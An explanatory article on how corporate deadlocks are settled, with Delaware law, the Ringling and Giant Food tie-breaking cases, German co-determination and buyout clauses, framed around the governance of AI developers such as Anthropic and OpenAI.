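# How AI developers agree in advance to settle deadlocks over control

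## What a deadlock is and how rules can settle it in advance

A deadlock occurs when the people who share power over a company cannot reach the majority or consent they need to act. A board that votes 4–2 has made a decision despite disagreement, but a 3–3 vote decides nothing and leaves the existing state of affairs in place, which usually suits one side better than the other. Business partners can agree in advance how to resolve a deadlock. The English law firm Higgs LLP, in *What if there is a deadlock on decision making in your business?* (2025), compares such rules to insurance, which owners buy hoping never to use it.

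A company that develops advanced AI depends on more parties than most companies do. Founders have votes as directors and as shareholders. Investors also have votes, and they can refuse to fund the next round. Cloud providers and chip makers can withhold computing power, and employees can withhold their labour. Governments and courts can withhold legal approval, for example when a nonprofit wants to reduce its control over a business. Some developers have also created a mission guardian, a person or body with legal power to protect the company's stated purpose against its owners or managers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, this guardian is a trust. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it is a nonprofit foundation.

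Only some of these powers come from votes. A cloud provider or a group of researchers can lose every vote and still halt the company by leaving, so the rules below cover departures as well as votes.

### Tied boards, tied shareholders and mutual vetoes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law supplies most of the background. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a motion needs the votes of a majority of the directors present. If all six members of a six-person board attend, a motion needs four votes, and a 3–3 split defeats it. An odd number of seats does not always prevent this. If seven directors attend and one abstains, a 3–3 split still defeats the motion, because the abstaining director counts as present. An absence, however, can let a motion pass. If only five of six directors attend, three votes are enough. But three of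 the six can also stop the meeting by staying away together, because by default a board needs a majority of its full membership to do business.

Shareholders tie when two camps hold equal votes. If two founders own 50 shares each, neither has the 51 votes needed to pass an ordinary resolution, and rival candidates for the board get 50 votes apiece. A camp can include more than one person. At TransPerfect, a translation company, Elizabeth Elting owned 50 percent, Philip Shawe 49 percent and Shawe's mother 1 percent, according to *Shawe v. Elting*, a case note by the law firm Potter Anderson. Elting and Shawe were also the only two directors, so neither the shareholders nor the board could break the other's tie. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to one, the appointment of a custodian (someone a court puts in charge of running or selling a deadlocked company).

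The remaining form of deadlock can arise without a tie, when a decision needs the approval of two bodies and one refuses. The standard example is amending a Delaware company's charter, the founding document that fixes share classes and votes. The board must propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it. If all seven directors want an amendment but the holders of only 45 out of 100 shares vote for it, it fails. If the holders of 90 shares want it but the directors oppose it 4–3, it never comes to a shareholder vote, because shareholders cannot start the process, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of law textbooks.

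A very small holding can carry the same power. Under the Delaware Code, a class of shares votes separately on any amendment that would harm its special rights. If a company has a million ordinary shares and ten special ones, the holders of five special shares can block such an amendment. A contract can also include a veto right, which is a rule that a listed decision needs the consent of a named holder, class or director. For example, the investment bank Moelis & Co. promised its founder that the board would not take various actions without the founder's consent, as Akin Gump describes in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026).

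One form of deadlock can turn into another. A majority shareholder can normally end a tie on the board by removing directors. In *Salamone v. Gorman*, a 2014 case, the majority shareholder could not break a board deadlock because a shareholder voting agreement had created it. Morris James, in *Court Of Chancery Discusses Bylaw To Remove Officers*, calls the case unusual. The shareholder then tried to bypass the directors with a new bylaw that let shareholders remove officers, but the court doubted that the bylaw was valid.

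### What happens when nobody agreed a rule

Delaware's default rules mostly favour whoever is already on the board. A director whose term has ended stays on as a "holdover director" until a successor is elected and takes the seat, the director resigns, or the shareholders vote for removal. Suppose founders A and B each own half the shares, and the board has two directors allied with A and one allied with B. Every annual election ends in a 50–50 deadlock, so the same three directors stay and A's allies keep running the company, which in practice gives A control.

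A few statutory rules limit this. If the company is more than 30 days late in holding its annual meeting, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. Under the Delaware Code, the shares represented at that meeting count as a quorum, so a faction can't block it by staying away. When one member of a board split 3–3 resigns, the remaining directors by default fill the seat by majority vote, so the faction that lost a member may also lose control of the board. Voting trusts, in which shareholders hand their votes to trustees, also have a default rule. If four trustees split 2–2 over how to cast a block of 100 votes, 50 go each way and cancel out.

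As a last resort, a shareholder can ask the court to appoint a custodian when the shareholders have failed to elect successors to directors whose terms have expired. The other deadlock ground is narrower and applies only when a division among the directors threatens the business with irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot end it. Neither ground, as worded, covers a united board facing an outside body that withholds consent. Parties who give each other vetoes therefore have more need than most to write their own rules for resolving a deadlock.

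### The families of rule

Most of the arrangements that companies write for themselves belong to one of these families, and many companies combine several:

- A casting vote is an extra vote for one person that counts only when the others tie, so that 3–3 becomes 4–3. A tie-breaking share does similar work: it has little or no economic value and exists to give its holder a deciding vote or a board seat.
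- An outside decider, such as an arbitrator, an expert panel or an additional director, answers the question that the parties cannot settle.
- A veto with a fallback lets the holder refuse, but fixes what follows a refusal, for instance a waiting period after which the decision takes effect, or a vote by another body.
- A shareholder override lets a large majority of shareholders change or end a protective body without that body's consent. With a threshold of 85 percent, holders of a little over 15 percent can keep the body in place.
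- A buyout clause is an agreed procedure by which one owner buys out another. In the "shotgun" form one owner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it, which gives the first a reason to name a fair one.
- An exit right lets a party leave with its money, shares, contract or work, for example by having the company redeem its shares or convert them to debt.
- A sunset ends a special right after a date or an event, such as a founder's departure.

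On an evenly split board, choosing who gets the casting vote decides in advance who wins. Using an outside decider avoids that, but the outsider may know the business less well. Buyout clauses and exit rights separate the parties without resolving the disputed question, which works poorly if the company cannot survive without the one who leaves.

### Which document the rule belongs in

A rule for breaking ties can be invalid if it is in the wrong document. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, decided in January 2015, the Court of Chancery considered a tie-breaking vote for one director. Such a vote is valid only if it is in the charter, as Morris James notes in *Court Of Chancery Explains Hierarchy Of Corporate Legal Principles* (2015). In a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, the court ranked the state's corporation statute first, then the charter, then the bylaws, which are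 the company's internal rules on meetings, notice, officers and board procedure. A bylaw that conflicts with the charter is void.

The charter can contain nearly every type of rule. It may give some directors more votes than others, or assign some of the board's powers to someone else. Under the Delaware Code, it may also require a larger majority than usual for any action. The Code also lets a provision depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", as long as the charter clearly explains how those facts operate. This gives outside deciders and sunsets a firm legal basis.

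Contracts rank below the charter too. A company may promise shareholders that it will seek their consent before acting, but under the Delaware Code no court will enforce against the company a promise that contradicts the charter. The documents also differ in who can change them and who can read them.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Board and shareholders together, sometimes with a separate class vote | Anyone; the company files it with the state |
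| Bylaws | Shareholders, and also directors if the charter allows | Shareholders with a proper purpose |
| Shareholder agreement with the company | The parties, on the agreement's own terms | Shareholders with a proper purpose |
| Voting agreement among shareholders | The shareholders who signed | Usually only the signers |
| Voting trust agreement | The parties, in writing | Any shareholder, at the company's registered office |
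| Trust agreement for a mission guardian | Whoever the agreement names | Outsiders, if the company publishes it |
| Commercial contract | The parties | Usually only the parties |

A company that lists its shares in the United States must publish its charter, bylaws and material contracts, so outsiders often see these rules in full for the first time when a company lists.

Directors cannot enlarge their share of this power on their own. In a 2006 case between Lions Gate and Image Entertainment, the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let directors amend the bylaws when the charter gave them no such authority. It also struck down a charter provision that let directors amend the charter alone, as Morris James reports in *Court of Chancery Rejects Invalid Bylaw And Charter Provisions*. A supermajority requirement in a charter can be lowered only by the same supermajority, so lowering an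 85 percent requirement takes 85 percent of the votes.

The Moelis dispute tested whether a control right can be enforced when it is written in a contract but arguably belonged in the charter. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held several of the founder's rights void because they took decisions away from the board. The legislature then changed the statute to allow such contracts, but this did not end the pending case. On January 20, 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. Because the company could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter, the court considered them at most voidable, meaning open to challenge but not invalid from the start, and the challenger, who had waited nine years, sued too late. The court did not decide whether the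 rights would have survived a prompt lawsuit.

### Public benefit corporations

Rules of this kind settle who decides, but not what the decider should aim for. On the second question, Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen the same legal form for their businesses, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

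The balancing duty is lenient. Under the Delaware Code, a director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of that decision. Suppose a six-member PBC board splits 3–3 over releasing a powerful model, with one side stressing its usefulness and the other its dangers. All six directors may well have done their duty, so the duty doesn't break the tie. It protects directors who give up profit for the mission, and gives much the same protection to those who favor profit.

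Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who hold at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together, may sue to enforce the balance. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, a listing would lower the required stake from $2 billion to $2 million. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the decision failed the lenient test.

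### Why directors may block proposals they like

It is hard to say how often boards deadlock. According to a summary of academic research on the website of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), 67 percent of directors report an inability to decide some issues, and 37 percent have met a dispute that threatened their company's survival. The summary cites the *Conflicts in the Boardroom Survey* (2014) for both figures. IFC, the World Bank's arm for private business, conducted that survey online in late 2013 with 191 board members. The survey's own figures are 67.2 percent and 29.6 percent, so the 37 appears to be a mistake. The 67.2 percent includes anyone with some experience of unresolved issues, so it does not measure deadlock itself, and only 15.6 percent of respondents called that outcome frequent. The respondents came from many countries and from sectors as different as banking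 and education, so the numbers are a loose guide to AI developers.

*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020), the research behind that summary, offers a reason why boards stall even when there is no tie to break. It models a board of at least three directors that meets twice. At each meeting the board compares the policy in place, such as the current chief executive, with one alternative, and a change needs a strict majority. Every policy has a value v between 0 and 1, which all directors and shareholders care about. Each director also gets a private benefit b from policies of their favourite type, and no majority of directors shares the same favourite. The chance that a given director's favourite type comes up at the next meeting is p, and δ is the weight directors put on the second meeting relative to the first.

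At the second meeting there is no future left to protect, and most directors have no favourite among the two options, so the board picks the one with the higher value. At the first meeting directors can see this coming. If they adopt a good policy now, each director's own favourite will have to beat it later. If they keep a poor one, the bar stays low. The board therefore keeps a policy of value v₀ in preference to a better one of value v₁ exactly when

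p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Suppose v₀ = 0.2, v₁ = 0.6, p = 0.3 and b = 4, and neither option is anyone's favourite. With δ = 2, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.9, so the directors unanimously keep the option they all know to be worse. With δ = 0.5, the right side rises to 2.4 and they adopt the better one. Directors who expect to leave soon have less reason to block, so Donaldson and colleagues include shorter terms among their remedies.

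The condition is hard to meet, at least with only two meetings. With three directors, p cannot exceed one third, so if both meetings carry equal weight, b must be at least 3, which is three times the distance between the worst possible policy and the best. Some people who run AI companies may hold preferences that strong about how the technology develops, but we can't learn from the model whether they do. The model's main illustration is Uber's search for a chief executive in 2017. The company went months without one, and Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew, calling the board "too fractured". According to press reports at the time, some people argued that Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, wanted a weak successor who would be easier to replace. That fits the theory, but it is hearsay about his motives.

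A casting vote would not help the board in the numerical example, because its directors all vote the same way. Confidence about who will hold the majority later would help. Directors who share a bias and know they will keep their majority have no reason to block a good proposal today, but they will also push through proposals they favour at the shareholders' expense. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders do better with a mixed board when biases are small and with a like-minded majority when biases are large. They also find that shareholders can gain by giving sitting directors just enough say over new appointments to prevent the blocking.

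Donaldson and colleagues discuss an earlier model of political gridlock, by Dziuda and Loeper, in which each party holds a veto and a policy stays in force until everyone agrees to change it. This gives each side an incentive to lock in its preferred policy as the starting point for later bargaining, and to resist even a change that would help it in the short term.

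## Courts accept tie-breaking votes, 1947 to 1976

Rules like these are of little use unless courts enforce them, and in the mid-twentieth century it was not certain that they would. The usual objection was that a shareholder should not be able to promise irrevocably to vote as somebody else decides, because a share's vote should stay with its owner. Delaware's statute provided one approved way to separate votes from ownership, the voting trust, but it limited these trusts to ten years and required shareholders to file the agreement at the company's Delaware office. The owners of a circus and the owners of a supermarket chain each wrote a tie-breaking rule outside that statute. In both companies, the side that disliked the outcome later argued that the rule was illegal, and the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument.

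### The circus agreement

In 1946 three members of one family held all 1,000 shares of the company that ran the Ringling circus. Edith Ringling and Aubrey Haley, both Ringling widows, held 315 each, and John Ringling North held 370. In 1941 the two women had signed a ten-year contract, which Judge Pearson (1947) reproduced in full in *Ringling Bros.-Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows Inc. v. Ringling*. They promised to consult each other before every shareholder vote and to vote jointly. If they could not agree, Karl Loos, a Washington lawyer who had represented both since 1937, would make a binding decision as arbitrator. Loos was to aim for good management and for as much family participation as each relative's experience and ability justified. Neither woman could sell her shares without first offering them to the other on the same terms.

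The contract was valuable because the company used cumulative voting. Under this system each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its owner can give all those votes to one candidate or spread them out. With seven seats, each woman had 315 × 7 = 2,205 votes, or 4,410 between them, and North had 2,590. The women could give five candidates 882 votes each. North could beat 882 with two candidates, but if he spread his votes over three, each got only about 863. The women were therefore sure of five seats if they voted together, but only two each if they voted separately, so the contract gained them one seat that would otherwise have gone to North.

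The women's 630 shares out of 1,000 were just enough to guarantee them five of the seven seats. A group is sure of n seats out of N when it holds more than n/(N + 1) of the shares, so five seats required more than 625 shares. North had 370 shares, six short of the number needed to guarantee three seats.

At the annual meetings of 1943, 1944 and 1945 the women agreed on their candidates and elected five directors each time. Before the 1946 meeting they agreed that Edith Ringling would elect herself and her son Robert, and that Aubrey Haley would elect herself and her husband James, but they could not agree on a fifth director. James Haley, who was attending for his wife because she was ill, had planned to propose a sixty-day adjournment but changed his mind on the morning of the meeting. Edith Ringling asked Loos to settle the matter. Loos directed both women to vote for the adjournment, and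 when the meeting went on to elect directors anyway, he directed them to give their fifth seat to a Mr. Dunn, who had sat on the board for several years. James Haley ignored both directions, voting with North against adjourning and casting all his wife's votes for her and himself.

| Candidate | Votes if both women had obeyed Loos | Votes as cast | Votes the Supreme Court counted |
|---|---|---|---|
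| Edith Ringling | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| Robert Ringling | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| Dunn | 882 | 441 | 441 |
| Aubrey Haley | 882 | 1,103 | 0 |
| James Haley | 882 | 1,102 | 0 |
| Woods (North's candidate) | 864 | 864 | 864 |
| Griffin (North's candidate) | 863 | 863 | 863 |
| North | 863 | 863 | 863 |

As cast, the votes elected everyone except Dunn and gave the Haleys and North five of the seven seats. The meeting's chairman instead applied Loos's directions and declared Dunn elected in place of Griffin. At the board meeting that followed, Dunn and Griffin both tried to vote as directors, for rival slates of officers, and Edith Ringling sued.

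### Why the court upheld the contract but did not carry it out

The Haleys and North argued that the voting trust statute was practically the only way to separate a vote irrevocably from its share, and that the women had not used it. Pearson replied that the statute governs transfers of votes to a trustee. Here, each woman had kept her own vote and made a promise to the other about how she would use it. Shareholders may vote for personal profit or on a whim, and they need not vote at all, so the court saw no reason they should not contract to vote together. It also found nothing wrong with a reasonable provision for an even split within the group.

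It helped that Loos had so little power. He had no role while the women agreed, and he could not enforce a decision himself. His rulings took effect only if at least one of the women, who each held half of their combined votes, wanted them to. The court therefore did not regard him as an outsider who had taken control of the shares.

The same reading of the contract limited what Edith Ringling could win. The lower court had held that when one woman refused to follow a ruling, the other gained an implied power to cast the refusing woman's votes. It therefore ordered a new election, which could have produced the five directors the contract was meant to secure. The Supreme Court found no such power in the text. It took the contract's statement that Loos's decision was binding to mean only that each woman had promised to cast her own votes accordingly. Aubrey Haley had broken that promise, so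 the court refused to count her votes, but it did not cast new ones in their place. It also gave her no credit for supporting two of Loos's three candidates, because the joint plan was meant to win the additional seat and her votes had defeated it.

North had signed nothing, so his votes stood. Without the Haley shares, the motion to adjourn failed by 315 shares to 370. It would have carried by 630 to 370 if both women had voted as Loos directed. Edith Ringling's votes elected three directors and North's elected three, leaving the seventh seat empty. The court left it vacant, partly because the 1947 annual meeting was approaching.

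Edith Ringling had won her case and got a board that could deadlock 3–3. She was better off than with the votes as cast, which had given her two of seven seats, and the Haleys lost both of theirs because of their breach. But the contract was supposed to prevent a stalemate between two shareholders, and enforcing it this way moved the stalemate up to the board. Nobody could carry out Loos's decision because the contract had no proxy, meaning an authority to cast another person's votes, in favour of him or of whichever woman accepted his ruling. Pearson declined to read a proxy into the contract when nothing showed that the women had bargained for one. The court did not have to decide whether an express and irrevocable proxy would have been valid, so including one might have raised a different legal objection.

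### Why the alliance broke

James Haley was first vice-president of the circus when a fire at Hartford, Connecticut, killed about 150 people in 1944. A court convicted him over the fire, and he left prison in December 1945, according to Florida Southern College's *Hartford Circus Fire*. A few months later he voted his wife's shares with North.

Ramseyer (2008), in *Ringling Bros.-Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows v. Ringling*, argues that the break came from the owners acting rationally rather than from a family quarrel. In his view, they cared more about jobs than about board seats. Edith Ringling wanted to advance her son and Aubrey Haley her husband, and both gained privately from doing so. Any two of the three shareholders had a majority, so the one left out had a reason to tempt one of the others away.

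Suppose control is worth 90 in salaries and favours to whichever pair holds it, and Edith Ringling and Aubrey Haley take 45 each, leaving North with nothing. North can then offer Aubrey Haley 50 and keep 40. Edith Ringling, who now has nothing, can offer North 45 and keep 45, and the bargaining starts again. Some pair can always improve on any split, which economists call an empty core. Control of the circus shifted much as in the example. North was president until 1943, when Robert Ringling replaced him, and James Haley took over in 1946.

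Ramseyer blames the law's failure to enforce the duty of loyalty, which is supposed to stop the people who run a company from enriching themselves at its expense. If every owner had received a return in proportion to their shares, none would have gained by switching partners. That explanation rests on a single company, and personal bitterness may also have mattered. But it does show that any tie-breaking contract between two of three owners holds only if breaking it costs more than the third owner is willing to pay. In 1946 nobody knew what that cost would be, because no Delaware court had yet ruled on a contract with these terms.

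The cycle ended in 1947, when Edith and Robert Ringling allied themselves with North and the Haleys sold their 315 shares, 175 to Robert and 140 to North. North then controlled 510 of the 1,000 shares, so he no longer needed a partner.

### Giant Food's ten-dollar share

The founders of Giant Food, a supermarket company in Washington, gave it a structure that could deadlock. N. M. Cohen and Samuel Lehrman incorporated it in Delaware in 1935, and their families owned equal amounts of voting stock in separate classes, called AC for the Cohens and AL for the Lehrmans. Each class elected two of the four directors. Samuel Lehrman died in 1949, and his children quarrelled over some of his shares. The settlement gave his son Jacob control of all the AL stock. The Cohens insisted on adding a fifth director because Jacob alone would otherwise control half the board's votes.

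Justice Herrmann (1966) explained in *Lehrman v. Cohen* that on December 31, 1949 the shareholders unanimously amended the charter to create a third class of stock, AD, and the board issued the only share in that class. The share had a par value of $10 and paid no dividend. Its holder would get back only that $10 if the company closed, but could elect the fifth director. The share went to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer since 1944, who used it to elect himself in April 1950.

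The company could buy the share back for $10 at any time if four of the five directors agreed. This safeguard worked only while both families were unhappy with Danzansky. The two Lehrman directors could not remove him without both Cohen directors, so he was safe once either family firmly supported him.

Danzansky attended board meetings regularly and voted on all business, but for fourteen years the two families' directors never deadlocked. Giant sold non-voting shares to the public from 1959 and told investors in its prospectuses that the AD share existed only to prevent a deadlock.

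On October 1, 1964, Cohen gave up the presidency. At the annual shareholders' meeting that day, the company proposed to employ Danzansky for fifteen years at $67,600 a year, slightly more than $1 million in total, with options on 25,000 non-voting shares. The Cohen family voted its stock in favour and the Lehrman family voted against. Danzansky held the single AD share, a $10 share with the ordinary rights of common stock apart from the listed exceptions, so he could vote it on more than the choice of a director. He voted it in favour, breaking the tie between the two families over his own contract. The board met the same day and made him president by 3–2, with the two Cohen directors and Danzansky himself in favour and both Lehrman directors opposed.

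Jacob Lehrman sued on December 11. The same day, Danzansky resigned from the board and used the share to elect Millard West, an investment banker who had previously been a Lehrman director and whose firm had helped sell Giant's public shares. The new board ratified Danzansky's presidency. In January 1965, after a review by West and one of the Lehrman directors, it approved the employment contract with some changes. The episode looks less like a simple seizure of power because a somewhat more independent board reviewed the appointment and kept it, though by then it would have been awkward to undo.

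### Why the court upheld the share

Jacob Lehrman mainly argued that the AD share amounted to a voting trust. Before 1950 each family had 50 percent of the voting power over the board. Afterwards each had 40 percent and Danzansky had 20, as though both families had given part of their votes to a trustee. The defendants conceded that if the arrangement was a voting trust, it was illegal because it had no ten-year limit.

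Herrmann answered that the families had lost voting power without giving up any voting rights. Each family could still vote all its shares as it pleased and elect two directors. Any company that issues new voting stock reduces the voting power of its existing stock in the same way, and this is not considered a trust. The number of AD shares and their price made no difference either. The company could have issued many AD shares with the same result, a point that also bears on Anthropic's much later single-share classes.

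Lehrman also argued that a share that carried a vote but no real financial stake offended public policy. Delaware's statute let a charter give stock whatever voting powers and economic rights it specified. It expressly allowed shares with no vote, and the court saw no reason to forbid the reverse. Herrmann also addressed the warning that companies would now use such shares to evade the voting trust statute. He replied that that statute was aimed mainly at secret combinations of shareholders, and that the legislature could close any loophole.

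Lehrman's remaining objection was that the four family directors had in effect delegated their legal duty to manage the company to a fifth director, who acted as an arbitrator. Delaware law did forbid directors to delegate this duty. But the statute put the board in charge "except as" the law or the charter provided otherwise, and the shareholders had made this arrangement themselves in the charter. The court found no rule that prevented shareholders from protecting a company against "the paralyzing and often fatal consequences of a stalemate" on its board.

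The Court of Chancery had ruled the other way in *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a dispute from the 1950s. Some shareholders had signed a contract requiring eight directors to submit a question to an arbitrator if seven of them could not agree. The court would not enforce a contract that took important management decisions away from the board, at least when only some of the shareholders had signed it. Herrmann distinguished the case partly because that arrangement was not in the charter. That distinction and the Ringling decision gave drafters a fairly clear guide. Shareholders could bind their own votes by contract, but any change to how directors decided had to be in the charter. The Moelis litigation was still testing that boundary in 2026.

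### What the fifth director could do with the seat

The Supreme Court ruled on whether the share was legal, but not on Lehrman's separate claim that Danzansky's appointment had broken the families' agreement and breached his duties as a director. A valid tie-breaking vote can still be misused, and the judgment leaves that possibility open.

Danzansky's 20 percent understates his power. Three votes made a majority on the board. If each family's directors voted together, any two of the Cohens, the Lehrmans and Danzansky could pass a motion, so his vote counted for as much as either family's votes. In a dispute between the families, each needed his vote to win, and the Cohens were able to offer him the presidency. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the Cohens planned this in 1949, when both families accepted him as a shared adviser.

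A casting vote in the strict sense would not have prevented what happened, because the four family directors split 2–2 over his appointment and the decision would still have come to him. The charter would have needed a different safeguard, such as a ban on the AD director taking a paid post at the company or a requirement that both families approve each new holder of the share, but it included neither of these.

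It is less clear how much Danzansky gained besides the salary. N. M. Cohen became chairman in 1964, according to Supermarket News' *Giant Milestones*. Danzansky was still president in November 1978, according to a White House notice, *Pennsylvania Avenue Development Corporation Appointment of Two Members of the Board* (1978), published by the American Presidency Project. But Claudia Levy's *Washington Post* obituary of Cohen's son Israel, which Senator Sarbanes (1995) had reprinted in the Congressional Record in *Israel "Izzy" Cohen*, describes Danzansky as a compromise choice with a titular post, while Israel Cohen ran the company. An obituary of the Cohen who ended up in charge may well understate his rival's role, and this one calls Danzansky chairman where the other accounts call him president. If it is right about who ran Giant, the tie-breaking vote earned Danzansky a title and a salary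 and secured the business for the Cohens.

The tie-breaking seat still mattered thirty years later. In 1994 the British supermarket group J. Sainsbury bought the Lehrmans' half of the voting stock for about $325 million and named three directors, as Supermarket News reported. Israel Cohen held the other half and controlled the other four seats, which left Sainsbury in a permanent minority on the board.

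### The German chair's second vote

The Cohens and Lehrmans chose a decider whom both families trusted and found out later which side he would take, whereas Germany's legislature settled in advance which side its decider would take. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) covers companies with more than 2,000 employees and gives workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Under a 1952 law, employees had held only a third of the seats, according to the metalworkers' union IG Metall. An equal split can produce ties, so the Act includes a procedure for breaking them.

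Companies with up to 10,000 employees have six board members from each side, those with up to 20,000 have eight, and larger ones have ten. The procedure starts with electing a chair, which takes two thirds of all the members, or eight votes on a board of twelve. If no candidate gets that many, the shareholders' representatives alone elect the chair in a second ballot, and the employees' representatives alone elect the vice-chair. The six shareholder members can therefore always secure the chair by refusing to support any candidate but their own. The employees could elect their own candidate only if two shareholder members joined them.

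Suppose the twelve members then vote on a plan to close a factory.

1. The first ballot is 6–6. A decision needs a majority of the votes cast, so the plan has not passed.
2. The board votes again on the same subject. The Act sets no waiting period between the ballots. If a single member changes sides, the result is 7–5 and the matter is over.
3. If the second ballot is also 6–6, the chair gets an additional vote, and the plan can pass 7–6. The vice-chair never has one.

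The shareholders' side wins whenever it stays united. If one of its members abstains, the plan fails 5–6, and the chair can't use the second vote because there is no tie. The employees' side can lose even when united, and its unity is less certain because one of its seats must go to a member of the executive staff, who may see a plant closure more as the managers do.

The employee members also cannot block a vote by staying away, because the German Act requires only half of the members to take part. The six shareholder members can therefore hold a valid vote on their own. On a Delaware board, by default, half of the directors can block a vote by not attending.

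The Act adds more steps before the chair can decide on hiring or dismissing top managers. An appointment first needs two thirds of the members' votes. If it falls short, a committee of four, with two people from each side, has a month to propose a candidate, and other members may propose candidates too. The board then votes again, and a majority of all members, or seven out of twelve, is enough. If that vote also fails, the chair has a second vote in a further ballot. The employees can therefore delay an appointment and use the time to argue for someone else, but they cannot stop one that the shareholders' side is determined to make. In 1979 the Federal Constitutional Court found that equal seating, combined with this appointment procedure, was compatible with Germany's constitution.

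The second vote can affect a decision even when nobody casts it. Employee representatives who expect to lose a tie have a reason to accept a compromise at the first ballot, such as a slower closure with better severance pay, and the shareholders' side has less reason to improve its offer. The pressure on shareholders to compromise comes mostly from outside the boardroom, because a chair who forces through a closure by 7–6 still needs employees to keep working.

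## Buyout clauses and court-ordered sales, 1987 to 2018

A casting vote settles one dispute, but the same people must still face the next one together. Owners who can no longer work together need a rule for separating at an acceptable price before the quarrel damages the company. Without one, an owner may ask a court to separate them, which usually takes longer.

### The escalation ladder

Joint-venture agreements often put their remedies in order of cost, so that the owners part only after cheaper steps have failed. Lawyers call this an escalation ladder. A typical one has six steps:

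1. The managers who disagree negotiate for a fixed period, often a few weeks.
2. They pass the question to senior executives of the two owners, who have less pride invested in the quarrel and may have other business to protect.
3. A mediator meets both sides and suggests terms, but cannot impose them.
4. An expert or arbitrator makes a binding decision. This works well for the meaning of a contract or the value of an asset, and less well for a question of strategy, such as whether to enter a new market.
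5. One owner buys the other out.
6. The owners dissolve the company, which means selling its assets, paying its debts and dividing what is left.

Each step needs a deadline, because an owner who likes the status quo could otherwise prolong the negotiations indefinitely. What the owners expect from later steps also affects what they will agree to in earlier ones. An owner who expects 50 from a buyout won't accept 40 in mediation, and the other owner has no reason to offer 60.

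### How buyout clauses set a price

A private company has no market price, and an outside appraiser may know much less about it than its owners do. Landeo and Spier (2013) argue in *Shotguns and Deadlocks* that valuing the company can therefore be especially difficult when its owners split up.

A call option lets its holder buy the other owner's shares, and a put option lets its holder sell shares to the other owner. A formula or an appraiser usually sets the price. Under a sealed-bid clause, both owners secretly submit a price, and the higher bidder buys the other's shares at that price. Under a shotgun clause, or Texas shootout, one owner names a price and must buy or sell at it, whichever the other chooses. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in a 2002 case that this risk "keeps the first mover honest".

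Suppose A and B each own half of a company. Each half is worth 60 to A and 50 to B, perhaps because A would run the business better. A names a price of 51 for a half, and B can either sell or buy at that price. Selling gives B 51, while buying gives B a company worth 100 for 51, a net of 49. B therefore sells, and A gets a company worth 120 for 51, a net of 69. Both owners end up with more than their halves were worth to them.

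| What happens | Who buys | What A ends up with | What B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A names 51, and both have cash | A | 69 | 51 |
| B names 59, and both have cash | A | 61 | 59 |
| A names 31, and both have cash | B | 31 | 69 |
| A names 31, and B can raise only 30 | A | 89 | 31 |

A low offer backfires if B has the money to buy A's share at that price. But if B can raise only 30, A can offer 31, and B has to sell a share worth 50 for 31. B would then be better off without the clause, because B could have refused the offer.

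B can limit the loss by moving first and naming 59, a price at which A would rather buy than sell. A might still choose to sell, knowing that B cannot pay. If B then defaults, some agreements let A buy at a discount. With a 10 percent discount, A would pay 53.1, which still leaves B far better off than with 31. Landeo and Spier also suggest letting the buyer pay over time and giving the owner who receives the offer enough time to borrow. The typical response period is thirty to sixty days. Courts may not protect an owner who failed to bargain for such terms. In *D'Angelo v. Leone*, a 2007 case, a New York court upheld a shotgun clause despite the owners' unequal wealth.

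### When each owner's valuation is private

In the example, A knew what the company was worth to B. Suppose instead that A thinks a half could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to B, with every figure equally likely. A lower price saves A money if B sells, but makes B more likely to buy. A does best on average by naming 55. If a half is worth 57 to B, B buys, and the company goes to B, who values it at 114, even though A values it at 120.

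Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, pointed out this flaw in buy-or-sell clauses and asked whether any procedure could avoid it. The procedure had to give the company to the owner who values it most, and every owner had to expect at least as much from taking part as from keeping their share. They assumed that each owner knows only their own valuation and that all the valuations are drawn independently from the same range.

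The answer depends on how evenly the owners divide the shares. With two owners, and all valuations in the range equally likely, a suitable procedure exists exactly when

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3

where r₁ and r₂ are their shares. A 50–50 split gives 0.5, which is within the limit, and an 80–20 split gives 0.68, which is not. The larger owner can hold at most about 79 percent. Somebody who owns nearly everything expects to sell and so gains from exaggerating the company's value. Equal owners don't know whether they will be buying or selling, so they gain less from lying in either direction.

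Cramton and colleagues also constructed a bidding game that works whenever any procedure can. For two equal owners, the higher bidder gets the company and pays the other the difference between their bids. Suppose the whole company is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to each owner, and turns out to be worth 80 to C and 60 to D. Their best bids are 32 and 18, so C gets the company and pays D 14. D's half was worth 30, so D has lost 16. Before the bidding, though, D could expect to end up with about 35 on average, because D might have won or been paid more by a much higher bidder. The guarantee therefore covers only the average result, so it offers little reassurance to founders who will go through this once.

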